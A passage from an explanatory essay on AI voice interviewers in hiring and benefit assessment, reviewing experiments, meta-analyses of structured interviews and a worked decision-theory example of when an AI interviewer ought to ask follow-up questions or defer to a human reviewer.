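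Human recruiters had the same guide and the same freedom as the AI but strayed further from the guide. According to *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog summary of an earlier 2026 version, the AI covered 45% of the guide's topics on average and the recruiters 38%. The AI's questions were also more similar to the guide's, with a similarity score of 0.59 against 0.43. When recruiters ask different questions, an applicant's chances depend partly on which recruiter calls, much as survey results can vary with the interviewer.

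Adaptive standardization does not go as far as conversational interviewing, in which the interviewer also explains what the questions mean. Applicants interviewed by the AI asked fewer questions than those interviewed by recruiters. The 2025 version treats this as an improvement, because applicants who asked human recruiters more questions were less likely to get an offer. The AI's prompts may have been clearer. But an applicant's question is also one of the few outward signs of a misunderstanding, and some people may not have asked because they did not expect a useful explanation from a machine. An agency that saw the number of questions fall would need to check whether people had understood more or had just stopped asking.

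The revised version also reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that this result is narrower than the others, because only some of the hires had performance records and the three measures covered different sets of workers and months.

Research on human interviewers also favours structure. In a structured interview, all candidates answer much the same job-related questions and are rated by the same criteria. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined how well these and other methods predict job performance.

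They mainly criticised a statistical correction. Scores usually vary less among people hired through a test than among everyone who applied. This makes the test look less predictive than it is, so researchers adjust the result upwards. Earlier reviews had taken large adjustments from studies of applicants and also applied them to studies of current employees, most of whom had been hired in some other way. About 80% of the studies were of current employees, so the reviews overstated many of the results.

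*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. The estimates from 1998 were 0.51 and 0.38. Structured interviews now had the highest average correlation of any method reviewed, ahead of intelligence tests and work samples. The average gap between Black and white candidates' scores was also somewhat smaller in structured interviews than in unstructured ones.

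A correlation of 0.42 means that a structured interview accounts for only about 18% of the differences in performance (0.42 squared), compared with less than 4% for an unstructured interview. Results also vary a lot between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues expect the correlation for a structured interview to be below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. They couldn't tell whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants as for experienced ones. A modest correlation is useful to an employer who has to choose among many applicants, but it is a weak basis for concluding that a particular person can't do the job.

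Recruiters in the Philippines experiment also had an interview guide, so the experiment did not compare structured with unstructured interviews. Its results are stronger evidence for keeping to a good guide than for using an AI interviewer.

### From call centres to benefit claims

These applicants wanted jobs that consist largely of talking on the telephone in English, so difficulty with a ten-minute AI call was relevant to the hiring decision. Difficulty with the same call would reveal very little about a claimant's disability. Most of the applicants were in their twenties, and the experiment did not test how the AI treats people with a speech impairment, an intellectual disability or a traumatic history. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best.

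The firm could also make an offer to nearly anyone who met its standard, because its clients kept needing staff. An extra offer took little away from the other applicants. But when a housing agency has far fewer homes than applicants, a person who interviews well moves ahead of somebody else, so an interviewer that brings out more from confident speakers can harm the other applicants.

Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm, titled Chief AI Economist, on 1 August 2025, after the experiment but shortly before the 2025 version of the paper appeared. The firm supplied the data but had no say in the analysis, and the researchers had registered the trial in advance as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025). These precautions help, but a repeat by researchers with no ties to a recruitment firm would be more convincing.

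Letting people choose their interviewer seems an easy way to accommodate those who dislike AI, but it can hurt weaker applicants. Among applicants offered a choice, 78% of those who made one picked the AI, and they had lower average test scores than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which weaker applicants end up worse off than they would with no choice if firms treat the choice as a clue to ability. An agency that offers a choice should therefore hide it from whoever decides the case. The recruitment firm partly did so, because recruiters handling remote applications couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or had no say.

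### People who don't finish, and skills they don't show

An AI interview can also come before a human one, to help recruiters decide whom to shortlist. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments testing this on micro1, a recruitment platform that employed two of the researchers. The first involved 1,108 people who had applied for technical jobs and completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw each person's résumé and a score based on it, while others also saw the AI's report on the interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing how the recruiters had picked them.

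Of the finalists whom recruiters chose with the AI's report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The experiment had only 140 finalists, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. In the second experiment, which made the AI interview part of a real application process, the pass rates were 54% and 34%. That experiment had just 70 finalists, and chance could explain the difference. Neither experiment tracked people after they started the job.

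Only a quarter of the people the platform invited to the 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Résumé scores, education, experience and gender explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed the interview but failed it reported a new job, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it. Aka and colleagues suspect that people who were more serious about finding work were more likely to finish. An employer may be glad to lose less serious applicants, but in a benefits system the people who give up may be those who are most ill or least able to use the software. Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues in which a compulsory AI-assessed interview especially deterred women and the best-qualified applicants.

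In the second experiment, 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé, but the AI rated them "Not Familiar" with it. Aka and colleagues call this misreporting. To check the ratings, they had an outside developer read 60 of the transcripts, and the developer agreed with 96% of the AI's ratings. But the developer was reading the same answers as the AI, so the agreement shows only that these candidates had not demonstrated the skill in the interview. Some surely had exaggerated, but others may have misunderstood a question or frozen. A transcript can't show which happened unless the interviewer asked again in different words.

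### Missing evidence and negative evidence

Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate for a support job what she would do about a customer who has paid twice. If she says "I'd help them get their money back", she hasn't mentioned checking whether there really were two payments. That is missing evidence, and the interviewer should ask another question, because the candidate may know that she should check. If she says "I'd refund it straight away, there's no point in checking", that is negative evidence and may justify a rejection.

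Agencies often count missing evidence against people. Michigan recorded an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and the VI-SPDAT gives no points for a skipped question. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends that recruitment software mark each claim about a person as supported, contradicted or unknown. When too much is unknown, the software should ask for a fact or defer.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tests rules of this kind on 540 answers that a language model wrote to interview questions about software engineering, customer support and operations. Some answers were meant to demonstrate a skill, some to describe bad practice, and some to leave out information that a judge would need. Each answer came in three wordings. Each system tested could advance the candidate, reject them or defer the decision.

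The simplest system scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria and took the average. It advanced candidates who averaged at least 3, rejected those who averaged 1.5 or less, and deferred the rest. An average can hide the difference between missing and negative evidence. Someone who scores 4, 4 and 1 averages 3 and advances, whether the 1 reflects a dangerous practice or something that never came up.

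Another system labelled the evidence on each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient. Alsayed then added two checks. One confirmed that any quotation the system relied on appeared in the answer. With this check, the system rejected a candidate if any criterion had negative evidence, advanced a candidate only if all three had positive evidence, and otherwise deferred the decision. The other check compared the three wordings of an answer. If they meant the same but led to different decisions, the system deferred all three.

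The table gives results for the last 216 answers, which Alsayed had kept for the final test. Coverage is the share of answers on which the system made a decision instead of deferring. Disagreement is the share of those decisions that differed from a reference judgment.

| System | Coverage | Disagreement | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 71.3% | 1.95% (3 of 154) | 62 |
| Evidence labels | 92.6% | 4.50% (9 of 200) | 16 |
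| Labels and quotation check | 90.3% | 4.10% (8 of 195) | 21 |
| Labels and both checks | 85.2% | 3.80% (7 of 184) | 32 |

No system was best on both measures. The average score had the lowest disagreement, but it deferred nearly four times as many answers as the evidence labels alone did. A system can always lower its disagreement by deferring the hard cases, so the two figures are mainly useful when read together.

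Comparing wordings was disappointing in this test. The check deferred 11 more answers, 10 of which had matched the reference. In each of five groups, the system had advanced the candidate under two wordings and deferred under the third, so the check turned two decisions that matched the reference into deferrals. It was more useful in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference.

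Most of the disagreements involved missing evidence, which is easy to overlook in a fluent answer. Of the nine disagreements under the evidence labels, seven concerned answers that the model had written to lack information, and none concerned answers meant to demonstrate the skill.

The reference is the study's weakest part. AI produced nearly all of it, and the same family of models wrote the answers, so the two may share blind spots. The model wrote 72 of the 216 answers to lack necessary information, but only 22 answers are marked for deferral in the reference. Either many of the gaps were not real, or the reference misses them too. Alsayed acknowledges these limits and does not claim that any of the systems would choose better employees. The study's process also ended at deferral. In a real interview, the AI could ask about the gap immediately, so it needs a way to decide whether asking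 is worthwhile.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer could change the decision and the improvement would outweigh the trouble of asking. In a hypothetical case, an AI estimates a 0.7 probability that a candidate is qualified. Wrongly rejecting a qualified candidate does 10 units of harm, including the candidate's loss, and wrongly advancing an unqualified one does 4. The choice of unit doesn't matter as long as it is the same throughout.

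If the AI decides now, advancing the candidate has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and rejecting her has an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it should advance her.

The AI could first ask a question to which 90% of qualified candidates give a favourable answer and 90% of unqualified candidates give an unfavourable one. The chance of a favourable answer is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Qualified candidates account for 0.63 of that, so a candidate who gives a favourable answer is qualified with probability 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.95. The table shows the same steps for each possible answer, and for a question where both rates are only 60%.

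| Question and answer | Chance of this answer | Chance she is qualified | Loss if advanced | Loss if rejected | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, favourable | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 9.55 | Advance |
| 90% correct, unfavourable | 0.34 | 0.21 | 3.18 | 2.06 | Reject |
| 60% correct, favourable | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 7.78 | Advance |
| 60% correct, unfavourable | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.57 | 6.09 | Advance |

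With the 90% question, the expected loss is 0.66 × 0.18 + 0.34 × 2.06 = 0.82. The question lowers the loss from 1.2 to 0.82, so it is worth asking if asking it adds a loss of less than 0.38. With the 60% question, the AI should advance the candidate whatever she says, so the expected loss stays at 1.2 and the question is worth nothing, even though the answer contains some information.

With these costs, an unfavourable answer justifies a rejection only if the question is more than about 85% accurate. Accuracy can easily fall below that level when some candidates misunderstand the question. Suppose that people who understand it answer correctly 90% of the time, while people who misunderstand it do no better than chance. If 12% of candidates misunderstand it, its overall accuracy drops to about 85%, and asking it no longer improves the decision.

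The damage is worse if the AI doesn't know about the misunderstandings. If it believes a question is 90% accurate when the true figure is 60%, it will reject people for unfavourable answers that mean very little. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.4 × 10 for wrong rejections plus 0.3 × 0.4 × 4 for wrong advances, or 3.28, which is nearly three times the loss from asking nothing. A figure of 60% is plausible, since accuracy fell even lower on the complicated cases in Schober and Conrad's laboratory when nobody explained the question.

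An AI that assesses the value of each question separately may also stop asking too early. A single question with 80% accuracy is worth nothing in this example. But if the AI asks two such questions and rejects the candidate only when both answers are unfavourable, the expected loss falls to 0.71, which makes the pair worth 0.49. This works only if the mistakes are independent. If the second question repeats a word that the candidate misunderstood in the first, she will probably make the same mistake again, and the AI will become more confident without having learned anything new. The second question should therefore ask about the same fact in a different way, for instance by asking for an example instead of a yes or no.

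The same calculation can include deferral to a human reviewer. Suppose a review adds a loss of 1 and the reviewer is always right. After a favourable answer to the 90% question, the remaining expected loss is only 0.18, so the AI should advance the candidate without a review. After an unfavourable answer, rejecting the candidate has an expected loss of 2.06, so the AI should pass the case on. The total expected loss is then 0.12 + 0.34 × 1 = 0.46, plus the loss from asking the question. Under this policy the AI can advance people by itself, but it never rejects anyone without a human review. Real reviewers make mistakes, as Michigan's staff did, and one who only rereads the same unclear answer adds little information.

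The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A firm with plenty of applicants might set the loss from a wrong rejection at 1 instead of 10. If it had to decide at once, it would reject the candidate, although she is probably qualified, because the expected loss would be 0.7 for rejecting her and 1.2 for advancing her. A firm that ignores applicants' time will also ask too many questions. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, applicants spent about 53 hours on AI interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

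The hardest number to obtain is the chance that an ordinary-looking answer is wrong. An AI that assumed the "2" on the housing form was 99% reliable would calculate that asking about guests was hardly worthwhile. The agency could estimate the real figure by having caseworkers question a random sample of applicants about their households.
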